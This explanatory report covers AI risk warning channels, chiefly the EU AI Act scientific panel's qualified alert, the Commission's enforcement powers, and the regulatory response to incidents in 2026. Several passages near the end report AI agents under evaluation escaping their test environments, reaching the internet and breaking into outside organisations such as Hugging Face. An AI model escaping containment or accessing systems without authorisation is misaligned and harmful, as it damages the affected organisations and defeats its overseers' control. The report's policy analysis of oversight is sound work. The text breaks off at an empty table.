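# Official warning channels for AI risk and whether their warnings can compel action

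## What an official warning is and when it binds

A warning channel is a standing official route by which a named body or person tells a decision-maker about a danger. Weather services, volcano observatories and intelligence agencies run them, and since 2023 governments have added several for artificial intelligence (AI). In the European Union, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the regulator a qualified alert, which is a formal, reasoned warning about an AI model. Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models for their governments. The International AI Safety Report and a separate United Nations panel bring scientists together to assess the evidence for many governments at once. Some laws also require AI companies to report serious incidents, and people who work at them can tip off the authorities.

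The models at issue are general-purpose. A model is the trained program inside an AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers make one by running a very large body of text and other material through a network of numbers, which are adjusted until the network can produce such material itself. It can then draft a contract, write software or answer a chemistry question, though nobody built it specifically for those tasks. With access to a browser or a command line, it can also work as an agent and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

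The EU's AI Act uses the term systemic risk for large-scale risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced of these models. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the market. Few companies can afford to build the most advanced models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for providers.

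### How the channels came about

- November 2023: Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and two of today's channels grew out of it. The governments there planned to work together on testing models, and according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) as its contribution. The countries present also agreed to support a shared scientific report on the most capable models. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, to lead it, as the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023) records. That project became the International AI Safety Report.
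- August 2024: The AI Act entered into force, in phases. Bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and the duties of general-purpose model providers in August 2025.
- August 2025: The UN panel came into being on the 26th, when member states adopted the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It has 40 members, according to the United Nations.
- June 2026: The EU's scientific panel received its members.
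- August 2026: On the 2nd, the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose models, began to enforce the Act against them.

Most of the advice came before the Commission had the power to enforce the Act. For a year, providers had duties under the Act, but the Commission could not yet investigate them, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Its powers began only days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) mentioned the hack alongside the coming start date in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

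### Why a warning may lead to nothing

On 29 October 2024, floods around the Spanish city of Valencia killed 223 people. Two days earlier, Spain's meteorological agency had given a 70 per cent chance of torrential rain, and at 7:30 on the morning of the flood it issued a red alert, its highest, according to Euronews (2024). But the agency could only inform, while the regional government had the power to send a warning to mobile phones across the region, which it did at 20:11. By then the water had already reached nearly 200,000 people, according to *Devastating “DANA” Floods in Valencia* by Martin-Moreno, Garcia-Lopez and colleagues (2025).

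The University of Valencia, which had the same agency's data, announced on the afternoon of 28 October, after an orange alert, that it was suspending classes. Martin-Moreno and colleagues do fault the early forecasts for understating how hard the rain would fall and how fast the water would gather, so the people who received them were not solely responsible for the failure. Still, the available information was enough for a recipient that was ready to act.

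Scholars of conflict call this the warning–response gap. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) divides the path of a warning into three parts: analysts have to understand the threat, the message has to reach somebody able to act, and that person has to take it seriously. A warning can succeed at one part and fail at another. The CIA's *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025), a book review, credits Bronning and Stenslie with a simpler division. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service does not detect and communicate the threat. In a Type B failure, it does, but policymakers do not act, which seems to be mostly what happened in Valencia.

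Part of the explanation is that the body that detects a danger often lacks the authority to act on it and has to pass its warning to one that can. A weather service has the instruments and trained people to forecast a flood, but few would give it the political authority to tell a whole region to stay at home.

Decision-makers also hesitate because acting on a warning has immediate and certain drawbacks, while the danger is only probable. Ikani gives the example of Israel before the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Its leaders were warned, but they were reluctant to mobilise because doing so would hurt the economy and might itself push Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. The natural response is to ask for more evidence, and in *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues find that decision-makers in conflict prevention do this too. But mobilising a defence takes time, and past a certain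 point even an accurate warning is of little use.

If officials acted on more warnings, they would risk acting on false ones. *Born to Warn*, from KCSI, an intelligence-studies centre at King's College London, cites the American warnings about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. False alarms also reduce trust in later warnings. Ikani recounts that the memory of Iraq was one reason Paris and Berlin discounted accurate American warnings in 2022 that Russia would invade Ukraine. The record of past warnings is also hard to learn from, because a warning that leads people to avert a threat looks afterwards like a false alarm.

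AI is harder for outsiders to monitor than the weather. Anyone with a radar can watch a storm, but an advanced model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, and the developer holds the logs, internal test results and unreleased versions. Outsiders with access to a model can test it, but they cannot easily see what it did last month inside the company. Even the EU's official experts had to ask developers what had happened. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that in autumn 2026 these experts contributed questions to formal requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after loss-of-control incidents. One question was in how many cases models had breached containment. The company that knows most about the danger would also bear much of the cost of a response, which gives it a reason to understate the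 danger.

### Trigger, owner and escalation

Emergency planners have worked on the gap for a long time, and much of their work is settling awkward questions before an emergency. Monnier and colleagues blame the gap partly on ambiguous mandates, unclear triggers and fragmented accountability. Each has a fairly simple remedy, at least in theory.

A trigger is the evidence or event that the parties agree in advance is enough to start a response. CERF, the UN's emergency relief fund, bases its schemes for acting ahead of disasters on triggers. For a storm, the trigger may combine wind speed, rainfall and storm category, all from national forecast centres. The planners also choose the activities and arrange the money beforehand, so that the fund can release it as soon as the readings meet the threshold. UNDRR (2025), the UN's office for disaster risk reduction, likewise holds that early action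 works best when people have agreed on the activities, triggers and decision rules beforehand. People still face uncertainty under such a scheme, but they decide how much evidence is enough before anyone is under pressure to wait.

An owner is the named person or office that must decide on a warning and answers for the decision. The Valencia flood shows what happens when the owner is unclear. In October 2026 an investigating judge saw "clear indications" that two former regional officials, the interior minister and the head of the emergency agency, could have prevented deaths. The judge counted ignorance of their own powers among their errors, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026). This finding is a step in an investigation, not a verdict. Martin-Moreno and colleagues say the power to send the phone alert lay with the president of the regional government. These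 accounts point to different officials, and it was probably no clearer on the day of the flood who had to decide.

Colombia is a more hopeful case. When the volcano Nevado del Ruiz destroyed the town of Armero in 1985, the country had no institution in charge of volcanoes, Flórez and Garzón report. By 1989, its geological survey was in charge of them. The survey issued daily updates and, on 30 August, told the local community that an eruption was imminent and that people had to leave. Nobody died when the volcano erupted. New monitoring stations also helped, as presumably did the memory of Armero, so putting the survey in charge doesn't fully explain why nobody died.

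AI regulation already includes the idea of an owner, but within companies. The EU's code of practice calls for providers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Even if a company has an owner for a risk, a warning sent to a ministry still needs someone there who has to decide how to respond.

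KCSI counts a conscious and informed decision to take no countermeasures as an adequate response to a warning, though the owner who makes that decision may later have to defend it. A warning system has to ensure that someone decides how to respond.

Escalation is the set order in which an unresolved warning moves to stronger measures or higher authority. For example, a rule might give an official two days to decide, after which the file goes to the minister. Escalation is easily confused with a rising level of alarm, which can occur without a stronger response. Spain's weather alerts rise from yellow to orange to red. On the day of the flood they reached red, but the authorities did not send the phone alert until more than twelve hours later.

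### Five degrees of binding force

Warnings also differ in what they oblige the recipient to do. They can be sorted into five degrees of binding force, from weakest to strongest.

1. The recipient may ignore the warning. An intelligence chief briefs a statesman, who is free to answer as Henry Kissinger reportedly did: "You warned me, but you did not convince me."
2. The recipient must process it. An agency has to log a complaint, read it and pass it to the right desk, and may then close the file without a word to anyone.
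3. The recipient must reply with reasons. A minister who turns down the advice of a safety committee has to explain why in writing.
4. The warning opens a legal power that the recipient may use. An expert body's alert gives a regulator grounds to demand documents from a company, and the regulator chooses whether to do so.
5. The warning requires a set action. Under the American rules for nuclear plants in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, "If any safety limit is exceeded, the reactor must be shut down."

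The steps between degrees are unequal. From the third degree on, the recipient must respond, which may matter more than it seems because a written refusal leaves a record of who refused. The fourth degree can look far stronger than the third but be weaker in practice, because a regulator with extensive powers and no duty to explain itself can ignore a warning.

The fifth degree isn't always the right one to aim for either. It suits reactors because their safety limits apply to process variables that the operator can measure, so the operator doesn't have to judge whether an expert's worry is reasonable. Where the evidence is a matter of judgment, as it often is with AI models, an automatic duty to act would force needless action on every false alarm, and experts who knew this might hesitate to warn at all. But discretion is what went wrong in Valencia. How much discretion to leave depends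 largely on how precisely anyone can define the trigger.

How binding a warning is also depends on who has the duty. A warning can bind a government without binding a developer. If a minister must answer an expert committee within a month, the company whose model worried the committee can keep selling it in the meantime. The reactor rule instead binds the plant's operator, who must shut down without waiting for an official to agree, and then notify the regulator. Similarly, a law may require an AI company to report an incident without requiring the agency that receives the report to do anything further.

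Many warnings about AI must go from an expert body to a regulator and then from the regulator to a company, and their binding force can differ at each step. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand information from providers, obtain access to their models, require them to reduce risks and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies have little room to ignore such an order, but whether the Commission issues one depends on what its officials decide to do with the experts' warning.

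## The EU scientific panel's qualified alert

Two laws govern the qualified alert. In the AI Act, Article 68 creates the panel, Article 90 sets out when it may send an alert, and Article 51 defines which models count as posing systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, adopted in March 2025, covers the vote, the deadline and most other practical matters.

The panel also advises the AI Office on how to test models and which ones to classify as posing systemic risk, and it can help national authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). In those tasks it mostly answers officials' questions, but an alert lets it raise a danger that the AI Office has not asked about.

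### Who sits on the panel

The panel has 60 members, the most that the Implementing Regulation allows. They serve in a personal capacity for two years, and the European Commission can renew their terms. According to the Commission's page about the panel, most members work in academia, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Their expertise includes testing what models can do, cyber offence and measuring computing power. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës.

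Nationality partly determined who was chosen for the panel. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, gets at most three members and, if someone suitable applies, at least one. At least 48 of the 60 members must come from these countries. Member states had pressed the Commission for national quotas, according to *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced models. The Commission filled 11 of the 12 places open to people from other countries. One went to Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also leads the International AI Safety Report.

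### What an alert may be about

Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model either "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 90*).

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, so the panel doesn't have to prove that the danger is real. The requirement that the risk be "concrete" and "identifiable" is harder to meet. A general worry that models are getting better at hacking would probably not be enough, since an alert has to concern a particular model and a danger the panel can describe.

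The phrase "at Union level" could also cause difficulty. A member who wanted to raise an alert after OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face would have needed some reason to think that the EU was exposed. The European Commission reports that the AI Office was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn, among other things, whether the EU was affected. But the panel would not have had to wait for the answer, because suspicion is enough for an alert.

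Under the Article 51 ground, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. To decide this, the Commission considers criteria such as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the size of the training data and the number of registered users. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers).

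A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

This model falls just below the threshold. Training it on another two trillion tokens would take it above, but nobody would expect it to become dangerous at that point. The threshold is based on the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. An alert could help because the panel can point to a model that used less computing but seems as capable as those above the threshold. If the Commission then classifies the model as posing systemic risk, its provider has to assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

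An alert must name the provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and include any other information the panel thinks relevant. It doesn't have to contain test results or internal documents from the provider, so the panel could base an alert entirely on published evidence.

### The vote

Any member can start preparing an alert without asking the AI Office. To send it, the panel needs a simple majority of its members, which is 31 of 60. The Implementing Regulation bases the majority on members, not votes cast, so being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If only 40 members took part, 31 of them, or more than three-quarters, would have to agree.

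The panel's rules of procedure could change this considerably, because they may allow a silence procedure, in which a proposal usually passes unless members object before a deadline. Members who did not respond would then help an alert pass. The panel may also add more specific procedures for alerts, though it can't set the threshold below a simple majority.

An earlier draft required a qualified majority, a higher threshold than a simple majority. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) called this bar unnecessarily high. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, pointed out that an alert does not automatically lead to a systemic-risk classification. It also expected a simple majority to reduce deadlock. The final text requires a simple majority.

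The argument for requiring a vote is that it is fairer to providers. In a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law), the European Commission justifies the majority requirement by citing an alert's possible implications for the company concerned. An alert can lead to an investigation, and if any one of the panel's 60 members could send one alone, some alerts would probably be weak or frivolous. If many were weak, the AI Office might stop taking them seriously.

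Specialists have a harder time winning a majority because the members work on very different subjects. An expert on biological weapons who saw a danger in a new model would have to persuade thirty colleagues, most of them from other fields. This could take a while if the evidence is technical or incomplete, and the rules set no time limit for this stage.

### What the AI Office does with an alert

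The panel sends its alert through a secure interface. The AI Office must then evaluate it and decide whether to take any measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, which include demanding information, testing the model and requesting changes from the provider. If the Office decides against all of them, it closes the alert.

Before it launches a measure, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented. Three panel members, a rapporteur who leads the work and two contributors, then advise the Commission on the measure.

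The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert, counted from the day it receives a complete one. This is quick for a regulator, and the AI Office is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. The draft had no deadlines for the panel's requests, according to the *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) by the ICCL, an Irish civil liberties organisation. The ICCL asked for a time limit on requests for documents, and the final text sets time limits for both those requests and alerts.

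The weak point in the two-week deadline is that it runs from receipt of a "complete" alert. The AI Office can ask for additional information at any time before its decision, and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. The wording suggests that the two weeks then start again, even if the Office asked on the thirteenth day. There is no limit on how often it may ask.

Suppose that on 11 January 2027 a panel member begins to suspect that a newly released model can break out of the isolated computers where companies test it. The member spends three weeks gathering evidence, drafting an alert and persuading colleagues. On 1 February, 31 members vote for the alert and the panel sends it.

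| Step | The alert is complete | The AI Office asks for more |
|---|---|---|
| A member becomes suspicious | 11 January | 11 January |
| The panel votes and sends the alert | 1 February | 1 February |
| The AI Office asks for information | – | 12 February |
| The panel supplies it | – | 5 March |
| Last day for the AI Office's decision | 15 February | 19 March |

If the alert is complete, the AI Office must decide within five weeks of the first suspicion. One request for information delays the decision by more than a month, mostly because the panel needs three weeks to answer. If the request paused the clock instead of restarting it, the deadline for the decision would be 8 March. Such requests may well be reasonable, since the AI Office should not investigate a company on the basis of an unclear alert. But an official who would prefer not to decide could also use them to delay.

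On the last day, the AI Office might launch a measure, such as requesting the provider's test logs, or close the alert. If it misses the deadline, the Implementing Regulation attaches no consequence and doesn't pass the alert to anyone more senior. The alert by itself places no duty on the provider.

### How far an alert binds

The Act's recitals describe the alert more forcefully than its articles do. Under *Recital 163*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon, the panel may send alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Under Article 90, however, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. A recital helps courts interpret an article but can't create a duty that the article leaves out. The two are consistent if "follow-up" means only the evaluation that the AI Office must carry out after an alert, though anyone who read the recital alone would expect more.

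On the five-degree scale, an alert clearly reaches the second degree, because the AI Office must process it and reach a decision. Article 90 also places it at the fourth, where a warning gives the recipient a power it may use. But the Commission evidently did not need an alert to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026, since it sent those requests without any publicly known alert. In practice, an alert mostly adds a deadline for deciding.

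The third degree, a reply with reasons, is missing. This is odd, because the same regulation includes it for lesser matters:

- If a national market surveillance authority asks for the panel's help and the AI Office refuses, Article 14 obliges the AI Office to give its reasons.
- If the panel asks for a provider's documents and the AI Office refuses, it owes the panel its reasons under Article 16. It also has to report regularly to the AI Board on such requests and what it decided.
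- If the AI Office closes an alert, Article 19 obliges it to do neither.

The AI Board hears about an alert when the AI Office is about to act on it. If the AI Office closes the alert, nothing in Article 19 or Article 90 requires anyone to tell the Board that it existed. The panel would presumably notice, since the interface has a function for closing alerts, but its members could be unsure whether the AI Office found their evidence weak, thought the risk tolerable or lacked the staff to investigate. They would then find it hard to know what a better alert should contain.

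The recitals don't explain the difference. Confidentiality can hardly be the reason, since all the members have signed declarations of confidentiality. EU law has a general duty to give reasons for decisions, and a court might extend it to a closed alert, but it is unclear whether closing an alert counts as a decision for that purpose.

### Whether the public would learn of an alert

The public would probably not learn of a qualified alert unless the AI Office or the panel chose to announce it. Article 12 of the Implementing Regulation lists what the panel's secretariat must publish: the members' names, CVs and declarations, the rules of procedure, the conclusions of hearings, and the "opinions or recommendations" that the panel gives in its tasks under Article 68. Even those stay private where publishing them would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic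 interests.

Qualified alerts are not on the list, and the Commission probably meant to leave them out. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute proposed adding alerts to Article 12 by name, with anything that would identify the model or provider removed, but the Commission did not adopt the wording. It also did not adopt the institute's proposal that the AI Office publish a summary of what it decided after each alert. One could still argue that the list covers alerts, because alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68 and an alert contains an opinion.

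An alert rests on a suspicion that may be wrong, and describing how a model can be misused might help somebody misuse it. These are good reasons not to publish an alert straight away, but they are weaker once the AI Office has closed the case, and weaker still for a summary that names no company. A panel member who disagreed with the AI Office would risk dismissal by revealing confidential information from the panel's work to the press.

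Hearings partly get around this. If at least three members ask for one, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing to gather evidence for an alert, and the list of participants and the conclusions must be made public. A hearing on containment failures, for example, would at least show outsiders what the panel was worried about.

### Independence from the AI Office

The AI Office receives the panel's alerts and also helps run the panel. It provides the secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest. The panel adopts its rules of procedure by majority, but the secretariat must propose the rules and agree to them. The AI Office therefore has a say in the voting rules for the alerts it receives. The Commission chooses the panel's members and appoints the chair and vice-chair after the panel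 recommends them.

Panel members receive pay only when they act as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. A member who spends weeks on an alert that nobody requested receives only travel expenses. Most members have other jobs, so the lack of pay could strongly discourage them from preparing alerts.

Members can still start an alert on their own initiative and vote on it themselves, and under the Act they take no instructions from anyone, so none of this amounts to a veto. A part-time body of 60 people needs an office to arrange its meetings and handle its files, and much of its work is advice, which would be of little use if the panel kept its distance from the people it advises. The more likely problem is that members will spend their limited time on paid requests and prepare few alerts of their own.

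### Independence from AI companies

Article 68 requires members to be independent of any provider (SpringLex, 2024). The Implementing Regulation defines this narrowly: during their term, experts may not be employed by a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The draft was broader and excluded experts with "financial or other interests" in a provider, as quoted by ICCL. Members must still declare any interest that others might reasonably see as a conflict, including relevant circumstances of close family, and the Commission publishes these declarations.

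Other EU bodies have stricter rules on experts' conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare interests from the previous five, including research funding. Uuk (2026) makes this comparison in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute about a separate group of experts who would test models for the Commission. The scientific panel's rules differ mainly in letting a former employee of an AI company join the day after leaving.

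A stricter rule would also have a drawback, because much of the knowledge about advanced models is inside the companies that make them. Uuk acknowledges this and proposes that, until August 2028, past ties should not disqualify evaluators. Zenner likewise thought some members could have research grants or testing contracts from industry if enough others had no such ties.

### Getting a provider's documents

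The panel can't itself demand anything from a company. To get internal documents, a rapporteur needs the backing of at least a third of the members (20 of 60) and must then ask the AI Office. The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary, which can be difficult without knowing what the company has. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete request. If it agrees, it may prepare a formal request for information for the Commission to send.

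A member working on an alert may be unable to make the request at all, because only a rapporteur can make it. The Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur for a task, in consultation with the chair, but the Implementing Regulation leaves unclear whether a member who has started an alert alone can count on being appointed.

If the provider hands over the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see them, and only for a limited time. There are normally two contributors, so three people would have read the evidence. It takes 31 members to send an alert, so at least 28 of them would have to rely on what those three could tell them.

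The rule can also become circular. In the example above, suppose the information the AI Office requested on 12 February was in the company's logs. The panel could get it only by asking the AI Office to have the Commission request it, and the alert would stay incomplete in the meantime. The AI Office could refuse or take two weeks to agree. If it agreed, the company would still need time to answer.

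The European Commission says these limits protect trade secrets, confidential business information and data security. Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since a leak of their training methods would help competitors and a leak of an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers. ICCL replied that the EU treaties already bind the members to professional secrecy and asked the Commission to delete the references to trade secrets, but the Commission kept them. A limit of three readers is easy to defend for a security flaw, but the same limit applies to a summary of test results, where it is probably too strict.

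### The record so far

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year from August 2025, when it could not yet enforce the Act against providers. The Commission believed the AI Office could act on the alerts even with few formal powers, and hoped this would encourage companies to sign the voluntary code of practice.

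The panel had no members for the first ten of the twelve months before the Commission's own powers started, so nobody could have sent an alert in that time. Applications were open until 14 September 2025, and the Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Zenner noted in October 2025 that there had been hundreds of applicants. The national quotas can't have made the choice easier, but it isn't clear whether they caused the delay.

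As of early December 2026, no qualified alert is on public record. The Commission mentions none in its accounts of the panel's work or on its page about the panel, which was last updated on 5 November. The AI Office could have received one privately, but the accounts suggest that the panel is still getting started. Its members first met in person on 23 November and discussed the scope of their initial work, according to the Commission.

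The page doesn't mention any rules of procedure either, although the panel must adopt them and the secretariat must publish them. Other bodies under the Act were settling theirs in the same month. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Advisory Forum, which represents industry and civil society, adopted its rules on 16 November, and that the AI Board endorsed new ones two days later. Without its rules, outsiders can't tell whether the panel has a silence procedure or how quickly it could vote.

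The lack of an alert isn't necessarily a failure. After the summer's incidents, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October and contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office was already acting by then, so an alert would have added little. An earlier alert could have mattered. If 31 members had voted for one on 3 August, the day after the Commission's powers began, the AI Office would have had to decide by 17 August whether to use those powers, unless it asked for more information.

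## What the European Commission can do after a warning, and what it did in 2026

When the AI Office acts on a qualified alert, it chooses among the powers in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. These range from asking questions to taking a model off the market, and the Commission can enforce them with fines under Article 101. None of them requires an alert, so the Commission can also act on a news report, a complaint or its own suspicion.

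### From questions to a recall

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text, it may ask a provider for the documents that the Act already obliges the provider to draw up, or for anything else it needs to assess whether the provider complies. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider may let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they send.

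The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, but it must first consult the AI Board. Article 92, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may check a provider's compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, and it may investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel". The words "in particular" mean that the AI Office can investigate without an alert. The article refers only to alerts about a concrete risk, not to alerts that a model meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk.

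The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedures, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The simplest access is what a paying customer has, a connection for sending the model prompts and reading its answers. The Commission can also ask for the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the network), access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers did. This is sensible, because a company that could read the test questions could prepare its next model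 for them.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it can choose them from the scientific panel without a call for applications. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is somewhat stricter than the rule for joining the panel, under which past contracts don't count.

Requiring changes is a further step. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

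- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern"
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

The Commission has to evaluate a model, which could take months, before it can make the provider reduce a systemic risk. Oddly, the law doesn't expressly require an evaluation before the Commission takes the model off the market, although a court would be unlikely to find a recall "necessary and appropriate" without strong evidence.

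A recall would also work better for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can cut off European customers. If it has published a model's weights, other people have copies that it can't get back.

A provider can avoid an order by committing to reduce the risk during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make the commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. If the provider breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

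All of this takes time, so the procedural rules also provide for interim measures. In an urgent case, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order them before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs to find only that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act (a prima facie infringement). Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures, so a provider might contest such measures in court. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

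### Fines and the rights of providers

Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million:

0.03 × €500 million = €15 million

Above that point the cap rises with turnover, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Below it, the cap stays at €15 million, which would be 15 per cent of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission must take the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement into account, so a small company would probably pay far less than the cap.

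The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. The provider can also ask to see the evidence in the Commission's file, though some of it may be open only to the provider's outside lawyers and experts. The provider cannot see the scientific panel's internal documents and correspondence. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

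Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which requires an authority to state the grounds for a measure and normally to hear the company before taking it. A provider therefore learns why the Commission acted against it, whereas the panel has no express right to learn why the AI Office closed an alert.

### Why a "request" is binding

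A provider can't turn down a European Commission request for information under Article 91. The provider "shall supply" the information, and the Commission's text of *Article 101* lists failure to comply with a request as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission could therefore fine a provider that refused to answer questions about its risks, even if it had managed those risks perfectly. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also notes that refusing an information request is finable on its own. A provider can likewise be fined for refusing access for an evaluation or not carrying out a measure under Article 93.

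On the scale of binding force, the Commission is at the fourth degree, but a provider that receives a request from it is at the fifth, because the provider must take a specified action.

The title of the AI Office's first requests leaves some room for doubt about whether companies must answer them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the office sent them on 24 August 2026 under the heading "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. The contents that Article 91 prescribes for a request closely resemble those of a simple request in competition law. The warning about fines that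 it prescribes covers only bad answers and omits the fine for giving no answer.

But the AI Act has only one kind of request. Neither Article 91 nor the procedural rules contain a separate "simple" category, and the fine for not complying applies to any Article 91 request. The Commission evidently reads the law the same way. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory" (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

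A provider that received the August letter therefore most likely had to answer every question completely and truthfully by the deadline, though it could ask for more time if it gave reasons. The letter didn't oblige it to change a model, pause a test or admit to anything. A company that ignored the letter might argue that the title had misled it, and this might reduce a fine, but it would be taking a considerable risk.

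### The incidents of summer 2026

The Commission had a test case before its powers began. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had left their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents had escaped the company's internal controls and downloaded four private collections of code. On 1 October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

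Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to a total of three outside organisations. Faisal reports that the company stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. Fortune (2026) reported the public announcement on 31 July.

In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about another case, according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*. Developers themselves must give this kind of warning. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "We have seen many losses of control recently."

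### What the Commission did

- 31 July: The Commission was in talks with both companies, as Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reported for Reuters. It had no power yet to compel answers.
- 2 August: The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models began.
- 24 August: The AI Office sent its first requests for information.
- 9 October: The scientific panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen.
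- October and November: The AI Office put questions about the incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which came from the panel.
- 23 November: The panel met in Brussels, and the AI Office briefed it on the first enforcement actions.
- 4 December: Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies.

The August and autumn requests differed in purpose and in how many companies they concerned, but they are easy to confuse because accounts of both mention OpenAI and Anthropic.

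| | August requests | Autumn requests |
|---|---|---|
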